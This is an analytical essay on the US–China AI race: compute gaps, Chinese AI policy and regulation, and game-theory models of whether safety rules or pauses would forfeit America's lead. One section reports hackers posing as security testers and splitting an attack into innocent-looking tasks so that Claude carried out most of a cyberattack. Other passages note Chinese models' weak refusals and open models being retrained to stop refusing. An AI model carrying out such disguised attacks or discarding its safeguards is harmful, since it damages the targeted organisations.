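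Several American companies also divide the country's computing power by training rival models, and they need many of their chips to answer customers' questions. ChatGPT has more than twice as many users each week as ByteDance's chatbot has each month. Chinese companies can also spend less by using methods that American companies have already paid to discover.

Benchmark scores alone make China look closer than it is, because they don't measure how many copies of a model each country has the chips to run. Suppose both countries had a model that could do a programmer's job, and America could run 16 million copies while China could run one million. The models would get the same score, but America would have a much larger workforce. This advantage would grow if companies came to rely on AI for research, because the country with more chips could run more experiments.

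### Money and electricity

American AI companies attracted $285.9 billion in private investment in 2025, 23 times as much as Chinese ones, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. This comparison overstates the gap in spending because it leaves out the state funds that invest in Chinese technology and what large companies spend from their own profits. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. That is more per year than the total private investment counted for Chinese AI companies in 2025.

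China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. They give away many of their best models, which attracts users but brings in little money.

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but it is short of chips to use it on. Qian complains in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans who fear losing to China often mistake resources such as electricity for useful capabilities.

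### Cheap and good enough

For many customers, a six-month lag makes no difference. Bloomberg Businessweek had seven models build a website for an imaginary coffee seller, and most produced one that worked perfectly. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that the job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with a model from Alibaba. But OpenAI's budget model did it for $4.35, so Chinese models are not the only cheap ones.

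Some American companies have already switched to Chinese models. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up that uses AI agents to run parts of other businesses, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from MiniMax, a company in Shanghai. Its founder told Businessweek that he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the latest models from Zhipu and Moonshot can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich, whereas hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work. A cheap model that can do a job is worth having even when a better one exists. If the paper is right, China has therefore come closer since early 2025 in the way that matters most to a business, even though its lag on tests has barely changed.

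### What Beijing's plans ask for

Getting cheap, capable AI into ordinary use is also the main aim of Chinese policy. In August 2025 the State Council published its AI+ Initiative, a plan to use AI throughout science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The plan's target is for adoption of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, continues this policy to 2030.

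AGI is marginal in both documents. They support research on better models and more computing power, but neither sets a date for AGI or orders a crash program to build it. A reader who knew only these plans would conclude that Beijing wanted better factories and hospitals more than AGI.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who both study Chinese technology policy, also think Beijing is mainly pursuing the diffusion of AI. On this view, Chinese leaders see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet that strengthens a country once people use it everywhere. DW reports that Chinese companies, short of the best chips, have concentrated on "good enough" open models, which businesses and government offices now use widely.

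The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in July 2025 that China now had a path to surpass the United States in AI, partly because its companies publish open models and learn quickly from one another. A country could win most of the world's customers this way without ever having the most capable model.

China's handling of American chips is better evidence of its aims than its plans are, because it meant giving up computing power. When the United States agreed to sell China the H200, Chinese officials restricted imports to help their own chipmakers. A government that thought the first country to reach AGI would rule the world, and that AGI was only a few years away, would probably have bought every chip it could. Chinese officials seem to think they have time to build their own chip industry.

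### Companies that want AGI

Some companies have much larger ambitions than the plans set out. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said that its goal is AGI. In a 2024 interview he said that money had never been the company's problem, but the American ban on advanced chips was. AGI has also been Zhipu's goal since its early years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective in AI. That September he described AGI as only a step toward superintelligence.

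Such statements are easy to make, and Wu had a reason to make his, since Alibaba sells the computing power that AI companies need. But investors seem to take the goal seriously. Zhipu had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and by July 2026 the stock market valued it at $65 billion, according to CAISI. That is more than 600 times its annual revenue, a price its current business can't explain. DeepSeek's conduct also fits its stated aim, because it has published research and given away models instead of trying to earn as much as possible.

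In January 2025 the Chinese government set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion, in addition to its much larger chip fund. The AI fund is about a sixth of what Alibaba promised to spend, and it can pay for factory robots as well as AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI such as a chatbot. The Politburo met a few months after ChatGPT appeared, so it may have meant the latter.

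The evidence fits a government that wants a strong AI industry and lets its companies chase AGI, but has not made AGI a national mission. That could change quickly. If one of these companies came close to a breakthrough, Beijing could direct chips, money and power to it, and the company would already have done much of the groundwork. American planners are right to prepare for this. But people who say that China is already racing to build superintelligence are making a version of the mistake Qian describes, because they attribute a few companies' ambitions to the whole country.

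### Spying with Claude

American fears also rest on what Chinese organizations have done. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but had broken into only a few. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese government sponsored the hackers.

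The hackers told Claude that it was helping a security company test its clients' defenses, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. According to Anthropic, Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

These are Anthropic's own findings, and some security researchers complained that the company published too little technical evidence for others to check them. A story about dangerous Chinese hackers also helps Anthropic's campaign for tighter controls on China. But the company risked its reputation by admitting that its own product had helped spies for days. Beijing says it opposes hacking and rejects such accusations.

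If Anthropic is right, Chinese spies are willing to use AI against American companies and agencies. That is a good reason for better security, but the hackers did not need China to lead in AI. They used an American model and risked Anthropic noticing. If Anthropic had developed AI faster, they would have had a more capable tool, unless the company had also become better at keeping them out.

### Copying Claude

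In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with the model, which Anthropic does not sell in China.

Distillation is attractive because recording Claude's solutions to hard problems is much cheaper than hiring experts to write them or letting the new model find them by trial and error.

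Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 (less than 1 percent) to DeepSeek, the company that alarmed Washington most. It said MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within a day of its release. If this is true, Polsia may have saved money by leaving expensive models like Anthropic's for one trained partly on their output. DeepSeek allegedly used some of its exchanges to have Claude write harmless answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which could help train a model to satisfy Chinese censors.

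Anthropic again had an interest in the accusation, which it used to argue for stricter chip controls. It could see the accounts and the prompts sent from them, but outsiders could not easily check who was behind the accounts or how much the answers improved any Chinese model. Several leading Chinese developers deny relying on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. China's commerce ministry also rejected similar charges that American agencies made in September.

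The copying is evidence that Chinese companies are trying hard to keep up. It is weaker evidence that they are about to pass the United States, because a company that trains on Claude's answers is mostly learning to do what Claude can already do.

### What China's AI rules restrain

China has regulated AI more than the American federal government has, though Americans who use the China argument often speak as if Chinese companies could do what they liked. China has had rules on the algorithms that recommend videos and news since 2022, and on deepfakes and generative AI since 2023. Companies have also had to label AI-generated content since September 2025.

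Under the 2023 rules, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to pass a security assessment and register the service with the government. Regulators had registered 346 such services by March 2025. Under an official testing standard, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions the company has listed as forbidden. The standard covers discrimination, privacy and commercial secrets, but the first danger it lists is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system.

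Chinese developers therefore face a kind of test before release that American federal law does not require. An American senator would be wrong to say that a month of testing is a burden Chinese developers don't face, at least for public chatbots.

But the rules do little about the dangers that worry people who want to slow down. They exempt research and products not offered to the Chinese public, so a developer can train a model of any size without permission. They also don't limit the model's capabilities. In September 2025 a Chinese standards body published a safety framework that discusses people losing control of AI, but companies don't have to follow it.

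Foreign testers have found gaps in the safeguards of Chinese models. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that required models to write working attacks on software, though it did turn down most openly malicious requests. CAISI found that it also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either. Even good safeguards would not have lasted, because anyone who downloads an open model can train it to stop refusing.

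Chinese law makes companies much more careful about what a chatbot tells people in China about the Communist Party than about whether a model helps a stranger break into a bank. Beijing has shown that it can impose rules on its AI companies, but so far it has used that power mainly to protect its own rule and public order, and has left the companies free to build more capable models.

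## Whether safety rules or a slower pace would cost America its lead

Whether a restraint would end America's lead of about seven months depends on how long it delays American developers. Publishing a safety plan might delay them by a few days, while a long halt to training could eliminate the whole lead.

### What testing and disclosure cost

The writer Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the milder rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He had in mind laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which apply to the largest developers. His estimate has five steps:

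1. Two nonprofits that test models, METR and Apollo Research, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company pays higher salaries, so he allows $25 million.
2. He expects GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests add at most a thousandth.
3. People who work at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1 percent of training costs.
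4. He adds another 1 percent for rules that might follow, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.
5. America has about ten times China's computing power. If training costs 2 percent more, it can still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best.

Other estimates support the figure for computing power, putting America's advantage at ten to 16 times. Alexander also thinks that a tenfold advantage gives America a lead of one to two years. If every doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, a 2 percent increase in costs shortens the lead by three to six days.

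Alexander's other inputs are guesses. He sympathizes with the AI safety movement, and the employees he consulted are anonymous, so a skeptic might want higher numbers. If GPT-6 cost a tenth of what he expected, the same tests would take up ten times as large a share of the budget. If all the rules together added 20 percent to the cost, America could still train a model more than eight times as large as China's, and the setback would be one to two months. He concedes that ten rules costing 10 percent each could change the outcome of a close race.

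Alexander is more worried about rules for the people who use AI. Colorado's 2024 law, since replaced, would have required schools, hospitals and businesses that used AI for decisions to check it every year for discrimination and offer appeals. A company that spends billions on training can afford a team of testers, but a small clinic might decide not to use AI rather than comply. Alexander thinks China hopes to win by putting AI to use, so he thinks such laws help China more than safety tests do.

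Some safety rules could help America keep its lead. SB 53 makes developers disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and the same precautions can keep out Chinese spies. Rules can also prevent an accident that turns the public against the whole industry. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* cites the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, which followed poorly enforced safety rules and badly damaged Japan's nuclear industry.

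### Delays, slower training and a pause

Delaying every release by the same amount could shorten America's lead only once, because engineers can train the next model during the wait. Under Trump's June 2026 order, the government can examine a model for up to 30 days before the developer's trusted partners get it. If every American model came out a month late, America's lead in released models would fall from seven months to six and stay there. It might not fall at all, because Chinese developers who learn from those models would also get them a month later.

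A law might limit the size of training runs or make companies use a fifth of their computing power for safety research. Each new model would then take longer to build, and the total delay would grow every month.

A full pause would stop progress at the frontier, but few people want America to pause alone. Even Pause AI, which Astral Codex Ten calls the most extreme of the campaign groups, mainly asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign.

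A simple illustrative calculation shows how much the difference matters. Suppose each country normally makes one month of progress per month, and America leads by L months. America then slows by a fraction r, and China slows by a share s of that amount because it has less American work to learn from. The lead shrinks by r(1 − s) months every month, so it lasts L / (r(1 − s)) months.

| America's lead and policy | China keeps its pace (s = 0) | China loses half as much pace as America (s = 0.5) |
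|---|---|---|
| 4-month lead, 10 percent slower (r = 0.1) | 40 months | 80 months |
| 4-month lead, full pause (r = 1) | 4 months | 8 months |
| 7-month lead, 10 percent slower | 70 months | 140 months |
| 7-month lead, full pause | 7 months | 14 months |

On these numbers, America could slow down by a tenth for more than three years before China caught up, even if China did not slow down. If America alone paused for two years, it would almost certainly lose its lead.

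Nobody has measured s. The water-skiing comparison in Business Standard implies that s is close to 1. Chinese companies copy American models on a large scale, so s is probably well above zero. But s would fall as China caught up, because there would be less to copy. During a pause, Chinese engineers could also keep studying what American companies had already released. Amodei's proposed crackdown on copying would lower s further.

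The formula's most important omission is AI that speeds up AI research. Suppose a model lets its owner do research twice as fast, and America builds it four months before China does. In those four months America makes as much progress as it used to in eight, while China makes four months' worth. Measured at the old pace of research, America's lead has doubled from four months to eight. China then speeds up too, and the gap stops growing.

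A pause at the wrong time could have the opposite effect. If America stopped for six months just before building that model, China would catch up after four months, build the model itself and spend the other two months pulling ahead. So the formula is a fair guide to a small slowdown while progress is steady, but not to a long pause while AI is taking over research.

### Whether a short lead is worth having

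In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the policy of dropping safety rules in order to win the race. He argues that the policy makes sense only if three assumptions are true:

- Durable lead: a burst of speed without rules produces an advantage that rivals cannot soon erase.
- Low drag: safety rules slow development enough to matter. (The name is confusing, because the assumption is that rules cause a lot of drag.)
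- Net security benefit: being first makes a country safer by more than hasty, lightly supervised AI makes it less safe.

He thinks all three are false. He argues that a lead would not last, citing how quickly AI gets cheaper. The price of running a model about as good as the original ChatGPT fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (pieces of words) in two years. He also points out that researchers often change jobs and take their know-how with them, and that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had gone to university in China.

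Arbel and Tokson give the best example of how knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. But every competitor could see from the release that the approach was worth trying, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. The copying goes both ways. After R1 came out, Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done it.

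Arbel and Tokson also object to the word "race". The first country to land people on the Moon won the space race for good, but a country that builds the best AI model in March may have to build another by June to stay ahead. They conclude that a lead is worth having, as it is in other industries, but that a government should treat it as an ordinary trade-off against safety.

This evidence shows that America can't keep any one advance to itself for long. That doesn't mean America loses its lead, because its companies keep making new advances. American models stayed ahead on Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025, even though each of their ideas spread within months. Supporters of the China argument can fairly say that this lead lasts only as long as those advances continue.

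Some technological leads have lasted for decades, and Arbel and Tokson name two, in stealth aircraft and in the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on chips. America had a stealth aircraft in service in 1983, and China got its first in 2017. Knowledge was not the main obstacle, since the American designers had used equations that a Soviet physicist published in the 1960s. Arbel and Tokson argue that these leads depend on factories, huge investments and skills that people learn only by doing the work, whereas ideas in AI spread through papers, products and new hires.

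AI runs on chips, and China lacks the lithography machines needed to make the best ones. This gives America and its allies a durable advantage. A duty to test models does not weaken that advantage, because China would not get the machines any sooner if OpenAI spent another month looking for security flaws.

The strongest reply is that a short lead could be decisive if AI began to improve itself. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because they expect each improvement to be harder than the last, and chips and electricity to eventually limit the pace. China would then soon catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. If returns do diminish, they are right. If instead both countries speed up by the same amount, as in the example above, China stays as far behind as before. The lead would then be decisive only if America could use those few months to do something China could not undo, such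 as disabling China's nuclear weapons.

China would also have to let that happen. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a government might attack rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage, though it describes a war over data centers between nuclear-armed countries as hard to imagine. Skipping safety work would be most dangerous during those same months, because people would be handing over research to systems they had barely tested.

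Most of Abiri's evidence on whether rules slow companies down comes from other industries. Companies that tested financial products under the supervision of Britain's regulator got approval 40 percent faster than usual and later attracted more investment. But the regulator chose those companies, so they may have been better to begin with. Abiri also admits that rules can be costly, citing the 2010 American banking law, whose requirements cost banks more than $50 billion a year.

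His example of medicines supports both sides. The typical American review of a new drug took 26.6 months before a 1992 law let the government charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. It now takes about ten months. Well-funded regulators with deadlines can work faster, but ten months is longer than America's lead in AI. If an AI safety agency took as long as the drug regulator, American companies could lose their lead in released models, though not in models still in the laboratory.

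Whether speed makes a country safer depends on which danger is larger. Abiri argues that unregulated AI would bring cyberattacks and propaganda first, then biological weapons, and eventually systems nobody can control. American rules can make American models safer, but they can't stop an attacker from downloading a Chinese model with similar capabilities a few months later. America's lead gives defenders time to prepare for such attacks if someone tests the American model and tells them what to expect. A bank can repair its software in four months, but a country may not be able to develop and distribute a vaccine in that time. Testing also directly helps America reduce the risk that a company loses control of its own system, whatever China does.

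### Would China slow down too?

Two simple games, in which each government can slow down or race, show why people disagree about this. The first number in each pair is how good the result is for America and the second is how good it is for China, with 4 the best.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country most wants to race while the other slows down:

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
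| America races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

America gets one point more by racing than by slowing down, whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

In an assurance game, each country most wants both to slow down:

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America slows | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| America races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

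With these numbers, America should race only if it thinks China is at least as likely to race as to slow down.

Fear of a shared disaster can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance, if either country races, of an accident that leaves both with nothing. If America races while China slows down, America can then expect 70 percent of 4, or 2.8, less than the 3 it gets if both slow down. At any risk above 25 percent, neither country gains by racing if the other slows down. But if China races, the accident is just as likely whatever America does, so America still does better by racing.

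*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases a gloomy argument on that last case. It argues that in a race for AGI that only one side can win, a catastrophe would hurt everyone equally, so its severity doesn't affect either side's decision and both race. This is right if holding back does nothing to reduce the danger. But if one country can reduce the danger by slowing down, because there are fewer reckless projects or more time for safety work, then the severity of a catastrophe does affect its decision.

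In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a more realistic game in which two companies can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the best AI gets ahead of that research, the companies risk a disaster that would end both their profits for good. They race if the risk is low and voluntarily keep pace with safety research if it is high. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

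In the model, both companies do better by holding back if racing carries a high enough risk of disaster. If profits would grow by 10 percent a year when both race and by 5 percent when both keep pace with safety research, that threshold is about 5 percent a year. Higher profits from racing raise the threshold.

The risk of disaster may have to be very high before two rivals will both keep developing AI safely. In the game studied in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player earns 59 points if both develop AI safely, but 121.6 for taking risks while the other is careful, provided no disaster follows. With those payoffs, mutual safety is stable only if the maximum risk of disaster is above 51.5 percent. A government that expects a very large gain from winning the race may therefore accept a high risk of disaster.

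The game the two countries are in therefore depends on what their leaders believe. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" and has called the fear of AI catastrophes a hoax. These views fit the prisoner's dilemma. Xi Jinping called for AI regulation at a conference in Shanghai in 2026, and China's ambassador to the United Nations asked for a "consensus-based global governance framework" that September. Such appeals are easy to make, and a country that is behind has an interest in rules that slow the one ahead. China has also opposed international rules that might limit its own progress.

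China's domestic record is better evidence, and it is mixed. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months in 2023 while regulators assessed it, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. That delay counts against a claim Eric Schmidt once made in arguing against early regulation, that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." In July, while ERNIE Bot was still under review, Beijing issued its final rules on generative AI without the blanket licensing it had proposed, partly because it wanted the industry to grow. Chinese leaders have accepted delays to keep control of what people read, and have relaxed rules when they worried about falling behind. They have not yet shown that they would accept a slower pace to prevent an AI accident.

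### A larger lead or less hostility

In the two tables, a country either slows down or races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets each team choose how careful to be. Each team gives up some of its capability for safety, and the team with the most left builds the first powerful AI. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, the winner's level of safety is the chance that its AI causes no disaster, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

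The teams also differ in "enmity", or how much they mind a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose complete safety reduces a country's capability by one unit, America is 0.4 units ahead, and both countries know it. If America were completely safe, China could win by skimping on safety. America's safety therefore can't exceed its lead divided by the enmity between the countries, because above that level China would gain by overtaking it. With enmity at 1, America's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. With enmity at 0.5, meaning each country values the other's safe victory half as much as its own, America's safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. China could still overtake by cutting its own safety to 0.4, but a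 40 percent chance of a safe victory is worth no more to it than an 80 percent chance of a safe American one.

The model supports part of the China argument, because a larger lead lets the leader be more careful, which is why Aschenbrenner and Amodei want one. But in this example, halving the hostility improves safety as much as doubling the lead, so a policy that widens the lead by making China more hostile may gain nothing. A lead also helps only if the leader wants safety. The model's leader does, because it would lose everything in a disaster, but a real company may hope that others will bear most of the damage.

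*Racing to the Precipice* also finds that danger increases with the number of teams. America has several leading AI companies, so it would have a race even if China had no AI industry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the contest for first place from two other reasons a company hurries: the company prefers profits now to later, and it does not pay for all the harm a disaster would do to others. An agreement with Beijing would leave both reasons in place.

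### How verification changes the game

In the assurance game, each country wants to slow down if the other does. Reliable inspection can be enough to get both to slow down, because it can show each that the other has. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, inspection doesn't help, because each country would rather race even when it knows the other has slowed down.

But countries choose their pace repeatedly. Suppose each number in the prisoner's dilemma table is a monthly payoff, and America promises to slow down only as long as China does. If China cheats, it gains one point a month until America notices. Both countries then race, and China gets one point a month less than it would have under the agreement. If America notices within two months, cheating leaves China worse off once the race has lasted more than two months. If America takes two years to notice, China may be tempted to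 cheat.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because the longer a company can keep its best model secret, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues find that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities, but in their model each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot react, so a team that learns its rival is close can only cut corners. When countries can respond to each other, knowing what the other is doing gives them a reason to hold back.

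America's lead would make an agreement less risky for America. If it were seven months ahead and stopped completely while China secretly kept going, it would still be about five months ahead if inspectors caught the cheating after two months. China would have less protection if America cheated, which is one reason Beijing might want stricter inspections or refuse the agreement. If AI sped up research, each month of undetected cheating would be more dangerous for both countries.

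Large data centers are hard to hide because they use so much power, and chips that report their location would be easier to count. Software is much harder to inspect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that better methods may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available computers, so inspections based on chips might work only for a while. It is also unclear whether either government would let the other's inspectors into its most valuable laboratories.

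Some kinds of cooperation don't require inspectors. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want a rogue Soviet officer to launch one. America could share methods for keeping AI under control for the same reason, as long as those methods didn't also make Chinese models more capable.

### Does talk of a race create one?

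Arbel and Tokson suggest that the AI race may be a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. On this view, talk of a race is enough to start a security dilemma.

The history only partly supports the idea that American talk of an AI race spurred China to compete. China published its plan to lead the world in AI before such talk became common in the United States, so the talk did not create the ambition. Chinese officials have since adopted similar language. In February 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the Communist Party's main newspaper that AI was a "strategic commanding height" in the competition among major powers. His article shows how China's establishment talks about AI, but not that it learned to do so from Americans.

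China has reacted more clearly to American actions than to American rhetoric. At the United Nations in 2023, nine months after Washington restricted chip exports, China's ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and maliciously obstructing other countries' development. Beijing would probably have made this complaint about blocked technology even if no American had ever used the word "race". The best evidence about the effect of the rhetoric still comes from the participant at the Shanghai meeting who told Samm Sacks that the White House plan made it hard to argue for safety in China.

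*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet appear to be racing toward superintelligence. The paper finds none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. China also limits imports of Nvidia's chips, which suggests that American talk of a race has not yet convinced its leaders that they are in one. The paper warns that China may feel compelled to start racing if the American story of a race takes hold.

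So far, the belief that America must speed up AI because of China has sped up America more than China. Hegseth told the Pentagon to put speed first and Trump postponed a testing order, and neither had to show that China was doing the same.
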